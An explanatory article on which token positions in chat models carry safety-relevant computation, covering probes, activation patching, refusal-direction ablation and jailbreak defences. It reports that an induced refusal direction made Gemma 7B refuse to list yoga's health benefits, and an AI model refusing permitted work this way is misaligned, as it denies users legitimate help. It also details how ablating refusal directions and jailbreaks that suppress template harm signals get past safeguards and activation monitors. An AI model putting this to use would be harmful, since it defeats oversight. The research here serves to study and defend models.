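# Which token positions carry safety-relevant computation in chat models

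## Chat templates and how information moves between tokens

A chat model is a large language model trained to reply to a user's messages. Software first splits the conversation into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, which is its internal state at that position. Each layer updates this list, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token.

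AI safety researchers study a model's internal states because its text is an unreliable guide to how the model produced it. They look for signs that the model has recognised a request as harmful, is about to refuse, is lying, or is obeying one instruction over another. Some build monitors on these signs, and some change the states to see whether the model's behaviour changes too. All of them have to choose a token position, which is a place in the sequence of tokens with its own internal state at every layer. They might pick the last word of the user's request, the fixed formatting tokens that follow it, or the words of the answer. The choice affects what they find, partly because the design of these models prevents some positions from holding any information about the request.

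### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta whose weights anyone can download, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. A common word usually takes one token and a rare word several. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the model's output at this stage as a table of numbers with one row for each token position. The length of a row is the model's internal width, which ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

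Each row begins as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for the token and that depends on nothing else. Every layer then adds two contributions to it:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Layers read from it and add their results to it, and each result stays there unless a later layer removes it. They analyzed only toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the addition rule is part of the architecture and does not depend on size. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, start from the same rule for chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

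The two contributions do different jobs. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that works on one position at a time. It can transform what the state already contains, but it cannot fetch anything from another token. Attention does the fetching. An attention layer has many heads working in parallel, and each head goes through three steps at a given position *i*. It compares position *i* with the positions available to it and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. It extracts a vector from the state at each of those positions. Then it sums the extracted vectors according to the weights and adds a transformed version of the sum to the residual stream at *i*. In symbols, with *A*ᵢⱼ for the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, *x*ⱼ for the state at *j*, and *W*ᵥ and *W*ₒ for two matrices that the head learned in training:

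head output at *i* = *W*ₒ · Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ · (*W*ᵥ *x*ⱼ)

An attention head's weights determine how much it draws from each token, but the information it moves also depends on its value and output matrices. A head can therefore put a large weight on a token and still move little information from it. For example, it may move little from an attention sink, a token that receives much attention whatever its content.

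### One request in the Llama 3 template

Hugging Face's software library guide *Chat templates* emphasises that chat models, like other language models, continue a sequence of tokens. The chat template is the fixed format that turns a list of messages into one such sequence, marking who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. Formats vary a good deal between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were fine-tuned from the same base model, but their templates mark the user's turn with different tokens, and either model would perform far worse with the wrong ones.

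In the Llama 3 format, which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documents, one special token marks the start of the text. Two more enclose the name of the speaker ("user", "assistant" or "system"), and another ends the turn. Line breaks are part of the format as well. One of Meta's examples is a single question, "What is France's capital?", which becomes 16 tokens:

| Position | Counted from the end | Token | Region | Part of the request it can draw on |
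|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16 | marker: text starts | template before the instruction | none |
| 2 | −15 | marker: speaker's name opens | template before the instruction | none |
| 3 | −14 | user | template before the instruction | none |
| 4 | −13 | marker: speaker's name closes | template before the instruction | none |
| 5 | −12 | two line breaks | template before the instruction | none |
| 6 | −11 | What | instruction | "What" |
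| 7 | −10 | is | instruction | "What is" |
| 8 | −9 | France | instruction | "What is France" |
| 9 | −8 | 's | instruction | "What is France's" |
| 10 | −7 | capital | instruction | all but the question mark |
| 11 | −6 | ? | instruction (last token) | all |
| 12 | −5 | marker: turn ends | post-instruction | all |
| 13 | −4 | marker: speaker's name opens | post-instruction | all |
| 14 | −3 | assistant | post-instruction | all |
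| 15 | −2 | marker: speaker's name closes | post-instruction | all |
| 16 | −1 | two line breaks | post-instruction (final prompt token) | all |
| 17 onward | | the model's own words | answer | all, plus the answer so far |

Position 11 is the last instruction token, and position 16 is the final prompt token. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* calls these t_inst and t_post-inst. Positions 13 to 16 form the assistant header, which marks the start of the assistant's turn. A longer instruction takes up more positions, but the five tokens before it and the five after it stay the same.

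Other models have similar regions with different tokens. Gemma's header has "model" instead of "assistant", and Llama 2 has no header, only a tag that closes the instruction. Many prompts also include a system message, in which the developer tells the model how to behave. In the Llama 3 format, it comes before the user's turn and shifts every token after it to a later position.

### What the causal mask rules out

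The last column of the table follows from the causal mask. When an attention head computes its weights for position *i*, the mask sets the weight of every later position to zero, so position 8 can draw only on positions 1 to 8.

Under the causal mask, the state at position *i* depends only on tokens 1 to *i*, however many layers the model has. Before the first layer, it depends only on the token at *i*. In each layer, attention at *i* combines only the states at positions 1 to *i*, and the MLP works on each position separately. If those states depend only on tokens 1 to *i* before a layer, the new state at *i* does too, and the same argument applies at the next layer.

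Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that once a model has processed a token, later tokens do not change its representation. Ordinary software for running language models relies on this to store the vectors that attention needs from earlier positions and reuse them for each new token, instead of recomputing the whole conversation.

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) leaves the template tokens before the instruction out of its analysis of safety mechanisms because they cannot incorporate anything from the instruction. The states at positions 1 to 5 are the same for every single-message prompt without a system message, whether the user asks about France or about explosives, so a classifier that reads only those positions can do no better than guessing. Later heads may well attend to the first token, but it carries no information about the request.

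A template token can hold information only about message text that comes before it, so what it can hold depends on its place in the prompt. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the system message describes an honest or a deceptive assistant. The model's activations can differ at every position from the first differing word onward, including the template tokens that open the user's turn. In a long conversation, the tokens that open the third user message can likewise hold information about the first two. Only the template tokens at the start of the prompt, before the first message, can never hold information about any message's content.

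Information builds up from left to right within the instruction, so the state at "France" cannot reflect that the question is about a capital. In a harmful request, the decisive word may come late, and the states before that word cannot depend on it. The last instruction token is the first position whose state can depend on the whole request. Later positions can too, and they can also use the results of computation at earlier positions.

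The order of layers also limits how information moves between tokens. Attention in a given layer reads the other positions as they stood when that layer began, so whatever the last layer adds at position 11 never reaches position 16. A researcher could still detect that addition at position 11, although it has no effect on the answer.

The attention mask determines only what a state *can* contain. We need experiments to find out whether position 12 actually holds information about the request and whether the model uses it. One such experiment is activation patching, which replaces a state in one run with the state from another.

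### Why researchers usually read the final prompt token

The model computes the first word of its answer from the final prompt token. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, it multiplies the last layer's state at that position by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry, which gives every possible next token a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Anything in the prompt that influences the first word must therefore have reached the final position, position 16, before this step.

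The first word of a response often shows whether a model is refusing. Arditi and colleagues found that each chat model tends to open its refusals with a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" for Llama 3. They could therefore estimate how likely a refusal was without generating text, by adding up the probabilities of the typical opening tokens at the final prompt token. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSMIC* that this method can mistake compliance for refusal, because an answer that begins "I can do that!" starts with the same token as a refusal.

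Post-instruction tokens are also convenient to compare across prompts. Instructions differ in length, so position 12 may be the end-of-turn marker in one prompt and the middle of a sentence in another. Counted from the end, the final prompt token is always −1 and, in Llama 3, the end-of-turn marker is always −5. A researcher can average the states at −1 over hundreds of prompts, knowing that the token is the same in each. The last instruction token also has a fixed offset, but it may be a question mark, a full stop or a word. According to Siu and colleagues, post-instruction tokens are worth reading because they carry little of the request's subject matter and because the model is preparing its first output token there.

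The final prompt token is usually, but not always, the best position for finding a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues searched all post-instruction positions in 13 models for the direction that controlled refusal most effectively. The best direction came from the final prompt token in nine models. It came from the fifth-to-last token in both Llama 3 models and one other, and from the second-to-last token in the remaining model. In Llama 3, the fifth-to-last token is the end-of-turn marker.

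A software setting can also change which token is last. Hugging Face's library adds the assistant header only on request. Without the header, the Llama 3 prompt in the table ends at position 12, so a script that reads the last token reads the end-of-turn marker.

### Probes, directions, steering and pooling

Once researchers have chosen a position, they need a way to read its state. The simplest is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. Writing *x* for the state, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant:

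score = *w* · *x* + *b*

The researcher fits *w* and *b* on labelled examples, commonly by logistic regression. Real states have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two, the first of which tends to be high for harmful requests. A probe with *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = −2 gives the state (3, 1) a score of 1, which counts as harmful, and the state (1, 1) a score of −1, which counts as harmless.

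Difference in means needs no fitting. The researcher averages the states at one position and layer over a set of harmful prompts, does the same for harmless prompts, and subtracts:

*r* = (mean state on harmful prompts) − (mean state on harmless prompts)

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then *r* = (2, 0). Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind and computed *r* at every post-instruction position in every layer. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, this gives 160 candidate vectors. At positions 1 to 5 of the table, *r* would be exactly zero because the two averages are the same.

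A difference in means can also serve as a probe if the researcher projects a new state onto *r* to get a score. Its direction may differ from the one logistic regression finds, because logistic regression is fitted to best separate the two groups, and the difference between their averages may not do that.

Steering uses a direction to change the model's states while it runs. Addition puts the direction in:

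*x*′ = *x* + *r*

With *r* = (2, 0), a harmless state (1, 4) becomes (3, 4), which looks harmful along the first number and is otherwise unchanged. Ablation takes the direction out. Writing *r̂* for *r* scaled to length 1:

*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*

Ablation turns a harmful state (3, 5) into (0, 5). This overshoots, because harmless prompts in this example average 1 along the direction. Siu and colleagues describe a variant, affine concept editing, that restores the harmless average and would give (1, 5).

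Researchers can extract a direction at one token position and apply it at others. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from a single position, then either added it at every position in one layer or ablated it at every position in all layers. If such an intervention works, the direction matters somewhere in the sequence, but the computation may happen elsewhere than the position where they measured it.

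Pooling combines many positions into one score or state. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several pooling rules. Suppose a probe gives four tokens the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.0. Mean pooling returns 0.3, maximum pooling 0.9 and last-token pooling 0.0. Taking the highest average over any two neighbouring tokens gives 0.55. Attention pooling learns from the training data how much weight to give each token. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues for pooling because a single state contains information from earlier tokens only in compressed and filtered form, so combining positions can recover information that no single position keeps.

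Pooling still requires a decision about which tokens to include. When Bajwa and Poesio trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, template tokens made up 53% of each training example. The researchers removed these tokens, whose wording never varied, because they diluted the average. Removing the tokens before the instruction loses no information, since their states are identical in every single-message example. Removing the post-instruction tokens may lose information, because their states can depend on the entire request even though their wording is fixed.

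## Readable, computed and used: three different claims about a position

If a probe at the end-of-turn marker recognises harmful requests almost perfectly, information about harm is readable at that position. But the model may have computed that information at an earlier token, and an attention head may have copied it to the marker. Later layers may also never read the state at the marker, in which case the answer doesn't depend on it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, note that researchers often conflate what they can recover from a state with what the model uses. Where the model computes the information is a separate question, so readability, computation and use each need their own evidence.

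A researcher shows that a signal is readable by training a probe and testing it on new examples. High accuracy is weak evidence about the model's behaviour. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes probes that recovered a property well above chance even when its values were random noise unrelated to the model's task.

To show that the model computes a signal at a position, a researcher has to rule out that the signal was copied from another position. One way is to switch off the components that write to that position and see whether the signal disappears. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) did this for factual knowledge in GPT-2, an older language model. In prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", the state at the last token of the subject ("Beats Music") came to encode many words related to the subject.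 The researchers cancelled the attention or MLP updates at that token, ten layers at a time, and found that most of this related information came from the early MLPs. Since MLPs work on one position at a time, they did this computation at the subject's last token.

To show that the model uses a signal, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the output changes, as Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) recommends. A good probe can rely largely on information the model ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found an overlap of only about 12% between the features a probe relied on and the features that drove the output of a Gemma 2 chat model. Removing features that were in both groups flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing the same number of random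 features flipped 1%.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is the most common test of use. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate it with a request for the steps to build a bomb and the same request with "cake" in place of "bomb". The procedure has three runs:

1. Run the model on the cake request and save its internal states.
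2. Run it on the bomb request and measure how strongly it leans towards refusing.
3. Run it on the bomb request again, but replace the state at one position and layer with the saved one. Let the later layers run as usual and measure again.

The measure, *m*, could be the model's score for "I", which often opens a refusal, minus its score for "Here", which often opens an answer. Writing *x*ₕ for the harmful request, *r* for the state at the chosen position and layer, and *r*ₛ for its value on the harmless (safe) request, the indirect effect is:

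IE = *m*(*x*ₕ | do(*r* = *r*ₛ)) − *m*(*x*ₕ)

The "do" means that the researcher sets the state by hand. The effect is indirect because it covers only the part of the request's influence that passes through *r*. Its size depends on the scale of *m*, so researchers often divide it by the whole difference between the two requests, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, do:

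NIE = IE / (*m*(*x*ₛ) − *m*(*x*ₕ))

A normalised indirect effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the patch made the model respond as it does to the harmless request. If *m* is 4 for the bomb request, −4 for the cake request and −2 after the patch, the indirect effect is −6 and the normalised effect is −6 / −8 = 0.75.

Patching can also go the other way, from the harmful run into the harmless one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the two directions test different things. Putting a harmless state into the harmful run tests whether the original state was necessary for the refusal, while putting a harmful state into the harmless run tests whether that state is sufficient to cause one.

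A successful patch does not show that the model computed anything at that position, because the patch also transfers whatever attention brought in from other tokens at earlier layers, such as those before layer 20 when the patch is applied after it. Patching detects only information that differs between the two prompts. The bomb and cake requests are both English instructions in the same chat template, so patching a state that carries only this shared information will have no effect.

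### Zeroing a component and blocking attention

Zero-ablation sets a state, or the output of an attention head or MLP, to zero, and it requires no second prompt. If the behaviour survives, the model can produce it without that component. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on something from the component, though not necessarily information about harm.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show that such damage can be largely unspecific to the task. For each of six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, they identified the attention heads and MLPs that mattered most. Zeroing a task's own set reduced accuracy on that task only slightly more than zeroing another task's set did. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing components and 5.4 with another. A researcher who zeroed only one set and tested only one task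 might have mistaken general-purpose components for task-specific ones.

Attention knockout blocks attention from one position to another and leaves both states in place. Geva and colleagues did this by extending the causal mask so that, in a chosen range of layers, one position could not attend to certain earlier positions. When they stopped the final token from attending to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The method tests whether important information travels directly from one position to another in those layers, but it cannot rule out an indirect route through a third token.

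Different interventions on the same model can suggest different answers about whether it uses a piece of information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small models trained on sequences of brackets. A probe could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the direction the probe used from the residual stream had little effect on accuracy. That result alone would suggest that the models didn't use the nesting information. However, blocking attention to the bracket that the model had to close next did affect accuracy, and further interventions on the vectors that determine attention weights showed that the nesting information helped direct attention to that bracket.

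### A worked example

Suppose a 32-layer model receives a harmful request. By layer 10, it has computed at position A that the request is harmful. In layer 15, attention copies this signal to two later positions, B and C. In layer 25, the final prompt token reads the signal from B, and the model refuses. Nothing reads the signal from C, and no layer erases any of the copies.

This table shows what a researcher would find by probing each position and by patching in the state from a harmless request:

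| Position | After layer 10 | After layer 20 | After layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | readable; patch stops the refusal | readable; patch does nothing | readable; patch does nothing |
| B | no signal; patch does nothing | readable; patch stops the refusal | readable; patch does nothing |
| C | no signal; patch does nothing | readable; patch does nothing | readable; patch does nothing |
| Final prompt token | no signal; patch does nothing | no signal; patch does nothing | readable; patch stops the refusal |

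After layer 20, a probe works equally well at A, B and C, but only B still affects the answer. Patching A at that point no longer changes the answer because B already has a copy of A's information. A researcher who patched only after layer 20 would wrongly conclude that A plays no part in the refusal, and might also conclude that the model recognised the harm at B, when it did so at A and then copied the result to B.

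Blocking attention would reveal the signal's route. Blocking it from B to A in layer 15 would stop the refusal, as would blocking it from the final token to B in layer 25. Blocking it from the final token to A would have no effect in any layer, because the signal reaches the final token through B.

The results change if the final token reads both B and C and the model refuses when either carries the signal. Putting a harmless state into only one of them then has no effect, because the other still carries the signal. The refusal stops only when both are patched. In the opposite direction, putting a harmful state into either B or C is enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this arrangement as an OR gate. If the model refuses only when both positions carry the signal (an AND gate), a harmless state at either position stops the refusal, but a harmful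 state at only one position cannot cause it. A null result from patching one position in one direction is therefore weak evidence that the position is unused.

### Why position and layer belong together

Experiments on real models show why a claim about which position or layer a model uses is incomplete unless it names both.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) asked 22 models pairs of yes/no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. It fixed the first answer to "Yes" or "No" and measured how that shifted the second. The two conversations differed in exactly one token, so the whole effect had to start there. In the Qwen models, patching the state at that token reproduced nearly all of the effect until 35% to 65% of the way through the layers. After that, the effect of the patch fell steeply because later positions already had the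 information. The state at the token still carried information about the size of the shift up to the last layer, much like position A after layer 20.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, found that the positions important for refusal also change with depth. They started with jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model answers it, and patched in small parts of the states from the undisguised request until the model refused. Changes at the instruction tokens mattered most in earlier layers, while in later layers the method relied almost entirely on punctuation and post-instruction tokens.

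A position can affect a model's output even when a probe performs poorly there. Huang and Chang studied an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the image patches containing objects, but patching the states at those positions changed the model's count. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching had no effect.

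*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) found a similar gap between layers in models that answer spoken requests. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a difference in means taken at the final prompt token separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at all four layers tested. Ablating the direction at every token lowered the model's refusal score by 7.10 in layer 16 but by only 0.10 in layer 8. Foo and Lee conclude that this shows where the score depends on the direction, "not where refusal is computed".

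The conclusion about dependence also needs care. Ablating the directions in layers 8 to 15 together lowered the score by 6.01. Later layers may compensate when a researcher changes only one early layer, but layer 15 also has a large effect on its own, so this experiment can't establish whether they do. *Refit the Probe* (2026) also recommends training a new probe on the ablated states. If the new probe can still read the signal, the ablation removed one direction but left the information available in others.

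Whether a position counts as used also depends on which output the researcher measures. Foo and Lee's ablations changed the refusal score by similar amounts in four models, but they turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers and none of DeSTA2.5's.

### A hard case: removing the chat tokens

Yeo and colleagues tried a simpler test on chat versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When they deleted the chat tokens that follow the instruction at the end of the prompt, both models refused harmful requests significantly less often. They attributed the drop to unfamiliar input, and not necessarily to an absence of refusal features. These features are components of the internal state that they had identified with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. The drop therefore doesn't show that the models decide at these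 tokens whether to refuse.

Deleting tokens gives weak evidence because it changes several things at once. It removes the states at those positions and makes the model predict its first word from a different token. It also removes the marker that ends the user's turn, so the most likely continuation may be more of the user's message. A model that continues the request instead of answering it will not refuse, whatever the missing positions contained. The model also has little experience of prompts without these tokens because it was trained on the chat template.

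The case remains mixed, because Yeo and colleagues also found that refusal features were most active on the chat tokens and that their activity dropped sharply when those tokens were missing. This shows that the signal is readable there, but not whether the model uses it there, since the unfamiliar format could have weakened the features. They suggest that harmful words earlier in the prompt trigger a signal that becomes active on the chat tokens. Their suppression experiment supports this: suppressing features related to harm reduced the activity of the refusal features on the chat tokens by about half, far more than suppressing random features did. But they suppressed the harm features at every token, so the experiment does not show which position supplied the signal.

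A cleaner test keeps the chat tokens but replaces their states with those from a harmless request. Leong and colleagues did this and found that the template region strongly influences refusal.

### Why zeroing and replacing can disagree

Zeroing a component and replacing its state with one from another run can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a component outputs 3 on harmful requests and −3 on harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever the output is above −1. If the output is set to zero on a harmful request, it is still above −1, so the model still refuses. Replacing it with −3, the output from a harmless request, stops the refusal, which shows that the component carries information about harm that zeroing did not reveal.

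Suppose another component outputs 7 on every request, and later layers stop producing sensible text if the output falls below 5. Setting the output to zero destroys the refusal along with all other sensible text. Replacing the component's output on a harmful request with its output on a harmless one changes nothing, because both are 7. The component is necessary for sensible text, but it does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

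*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage: deletion, which removes information that later layers need, and spoofing, which inserts a value that misleads those layers or is so inconsistent with the rest of the input that they behave abnormally. Zero has no special meaning to most components, so zeroing a component can do both. Li and Janson replaced components of GPT-2 with the constant value that did the least damage on a task about people's names. For the median component, this caused only 11.1% of the damage that zeroing did, which suggests that most of the harm from zeroing came from spoofing. They also ranked components by importance using zeroing and using mean ablation, which substitutes a component's average output. The correlation with the ranking from patching in states from a prompt with different names was 0.59 for zeroing and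 0.83 for mean ablation.

Patching can also create combinations of states that never occur naturally, and its results depend on the choice of the second prompt. For factual questions, Zhang and Nanda made that prompt either by replacing the subject with a similar one or by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. The strongest patching effect was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement. They suspect that noise partly breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend replacing words instead.

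Patching a position with activations from a closely matched harmless request is usually a more informative test of harm-related computation than zeroing it. If zeroing the position stops a refusal but patching it does not, the position may hold something the model needs for every request, such as the conversation format. Repeating the patch in the opposite direction, and together with other positions, can help rule out a redundant copy of the signal elsewhere.

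## Refusal and the template tokens after the instruction

The search for refusal inside chat models began at the post-instruction tokens, where Arditi and colleagues looked for their refusal direction in 2024. Several later studies reuse their method. Other researchers later patched the template region to study a separate question, whether refusal is determined at these tokens.

### Choosing one direction from many

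To choose among the candidate directions from every post-instruction token and layer, Arditi and colleagues tested each one on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts that they had kept out of the averages. They measured refusal as a log-odds score:

refusal score = log(*P* / (1 − *P*))

*P* is the total probability of the words that typically open a refusal. A score of 0 means that the model is as likely to refuse as not, and a score of −4.6 means a 1% chance of refusal. Each candidate went through three tests:

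1. Ablate the direction everywhere on harmful prompts and measure the refusal score. Lower is better.
2. Add the direction on harmless prompts and measure the score again. It has to rise above 0.
3. Ablate the direction on harmless prompts and measure how much the predictions for the first word of the answer change. The change (a KL divergence) has to stay below 0.1.

The researchers also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might do no more than stop the model from printing the word "I". Among the candidates that passed, the one with the lowest score on the first test won:

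| Model | Winning position | Layer (from 0) / total | Score on harmful prompts after ablation | Score on harmless prompts after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | −1 | 15 / 24 | −4.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | −1 | 17 / 32 | −5.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | −1 | 23 / 40 | −5.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 72B | −1 | 62 / 80 | −4.2 | 1.9 |
| Yi 6B | −5 | 20 / 32 | −6.7 | 2.0 |
| Yi 34B | −1 | 37 / 60 | −11.1 | 1.9 |
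| Gemma 2B | −2 | 10 / 18 | −14.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 7B | −1 | 14 / 28 | −12.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1 | 14 / 32 | −5.3 | 5.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | −1 | 26 / 40 | −4.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | −1 | 21 / 80 | −4.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −5 | 12 / 32 | −9.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | −5 | 25 / 80 | −7.8 | 0.1 |

In Gemma 2B, position −2 is the word "model", which names the speaker. The selected layer varies more than the position does, from about a quarter of the way through Llama 2 70B to over three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. The direction for Llama 3 70B only just passed the second test, in which adding it brought the chance of refusal on harmless prompts to roughly 53%.

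The table does not show that post-instruction tokens are better sources than the words of the request, since the search never included those words.

The researchers made ablation permanent by editing each model's weights so that no component could write along the chosen direction, then tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests. The share of requests that produced harmful answers rose from 7% to 79% in Qwen 7B. In Llama 2 7B, it rose from 0% to 23% with the default system message, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, and reached 80% without that message. Most general abilities barely changed. Adding the direction caused refusals of harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

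Arditi and colleagues caution that the name "refusal direction" describes the effect of changing the direction. The direction itself might represent harm or danger, which the model then treats as a reason to refuse. Much of the later evidence has the same ambiguity, because any direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts mixes harm with refusal.

Other template positions can supply usable refusal directions. In an online discussion, someone who repeated the method on Qwen 1 and Qwen 2.5 models reported that different post-instruction tokens yielded refusal directions at different layers. Each direction seemed to work well when ablated in the layers around the one it came from. Ablating it in one to three layers had little effect, while ablating it in seven or more worked about as well as ablating it everywhere. This report is informal and has no published figures, but it suggests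 that the position selected in the table is often one of several that would work.

### Attention shifts from the instruction to the template

Leong and colleagues asked whether models depend on the template region when they refuse. They studied Gemma 2 in two sizes, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one of the same length in tokens, and built separate pairs for each model because tokenizers differ. The lengths had to match because a longer instruction could attract more attention simply by having more tokens, and because patching needs a matching position in the other prompt.

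Their first measurement was of attention from the final prompt token, *T*. For each head, they added up the weights that *T* gave to all tokens in a region and compared the totals on harmful and harmless prompts:

shift = mean over harmful prompts of Σⱼ *A*ₜⱼ − mean over harmless prompts of Σⱼ *A*ₜⱼ

Here *j* runs over the tokens in the region, and *A*ₜⱼ is the attention weight from the final prompt token to token *j*. If 0.2 of a head's attention goes to the template on harmless prompts and 0.5 on harmful ones, the shift is 0.3.

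Across the models, some heads moved a large share of their attention to the template on harmful prompts, and few moved a comparable share away from it. The pattern was reversed for the instruction. For example, one head in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B attended from the final token mainly to the noun "tea" in the instruction on a harmless request, but to the word "assistant" in the template on a harmful one.

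The average shift is much smaller than in this example. In Llama 3 8B, the instruction lost 0.05 of the total attention weight and the template gained 0.045. In Llama 2 7B, the instruction lost 0.178 but the template gained only 0.025, and nearly all the rest went to the first token. Leong and colleagues suggest that these heads were using the first token as an attention sink and so retrieving little information.

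Some reasoning models show a similar shift towards a different template token. When the user turns thinking off, the template can include an empty pair of thinking tags before the answer. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified heads that attend strongly to the empty span between these tags on harmful requests. Removing these heads lowered the refusal rate more than removing random heads did, so they help the model refuse. However, removing a head also removes the information it carries from other tokens, so the result does not show how much the empty span itself contributes.

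### Patching what the final token fetches

Attention weights do not measure how much information a head moves, so Leong and colleagues next changed the information itself. They replaced the value vectors that each head extracts from other tokens (*W*ᵥ*x*ⱼ) with those from the paired harmless request, either at the instruction tokens or at the template tokens. They did not patch the last position, because doing so would have directly changed the state they were measuring.

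Their measure was a compliance probe, computed by subtracting the mean last-layer activation for harmful prompts from the mean for harmless ones, both at the final prompt token. A higher score means the model is more likely to comply. In cross-validation, the probe's accuracy averaged 98.7% across the models.

The researchers first patched both regions together, one head at a time, to rank the heads by importance. They then patched a growing number of heads in only one region, starting with the most important. Patching a few heads in the template moved the compliance score much of the way to its value on the harmless request. Patching the instruction did much less, and in most models a wide gap remained even as they patched more heads. The final token therefore seems to get most of the information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones through the template tokens, and little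 directly from the instruction.

The probe's accuracy measures how well it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Safety-trained models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, so a probe built this way cannot distinguish recognising harm from preparing to refuse. The researchers therefore also tested the models' behaviour. When they changed the template states while a model wrote its answer, the model complied with many harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused.

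A further experiment patched in the opposite direction, copying the state from a harmful request into a harmless one at one template position at a time. Patching template positions before the last one raised the refusal score most, mainly in the middle layers. Those states were enough to push the model towards refusal even though the prompt contained no harmful words.

Leong and colleagues also probed the template of Llama 3 8B for harm during jailbreaks. When a jailbreak failed, the probe classified the last few template positions as harmless in the early layers, but the share it classified as harmful rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of an undisguised harmful request. When a jailbreak succeeded, the share rose only modestly. The harm signal in the template thus correlates with whether the jailbreak succeeds, even though the template tokens are the same in every prompt.

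### Using a template probe during the answer

Leong and colleagues argue that this reliance on the template is a weakness, because a jailbreak that keeps the harm signal low there can get past the model's main safety check. Their defence repeats the check during the answer. It projects the state at each answer token onto a harm direction taken from the last template token. Whenever the projection passes a threshold, the defence adds the direction to the state, which pushes the model towards refusing.

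The method requires a template probe to work on ordinary words. In Llama 3 8B, probes from the middle layers did, and their accuracy stayed fairly high over the first 50 tokens of the answer. The researchers then tested the defence against three attacks. AIM is a fixed role-play prompt, AmpleGCG uses a trained model to generate suffixes that weaken refusal, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

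| Model | Attack | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The reductions are large, but the test favours the defence because it mostly uses kinds of attack the defence was tuned on. The researchers chose the probe's layer and position, and the threshold, using harmful answers obtained with PAIR or AmpleGCG, although for different requests. Only AIM was a new kind of attack, and it never worked on Llama 3 8B even without the defence. The attack results also don't show how often the defence would interrupt harmless answers.

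A probe direction from the template tokens can also identify harmful text in the answer, so the model represents harm in a similar way at both positions.

### Refusal features and their causes

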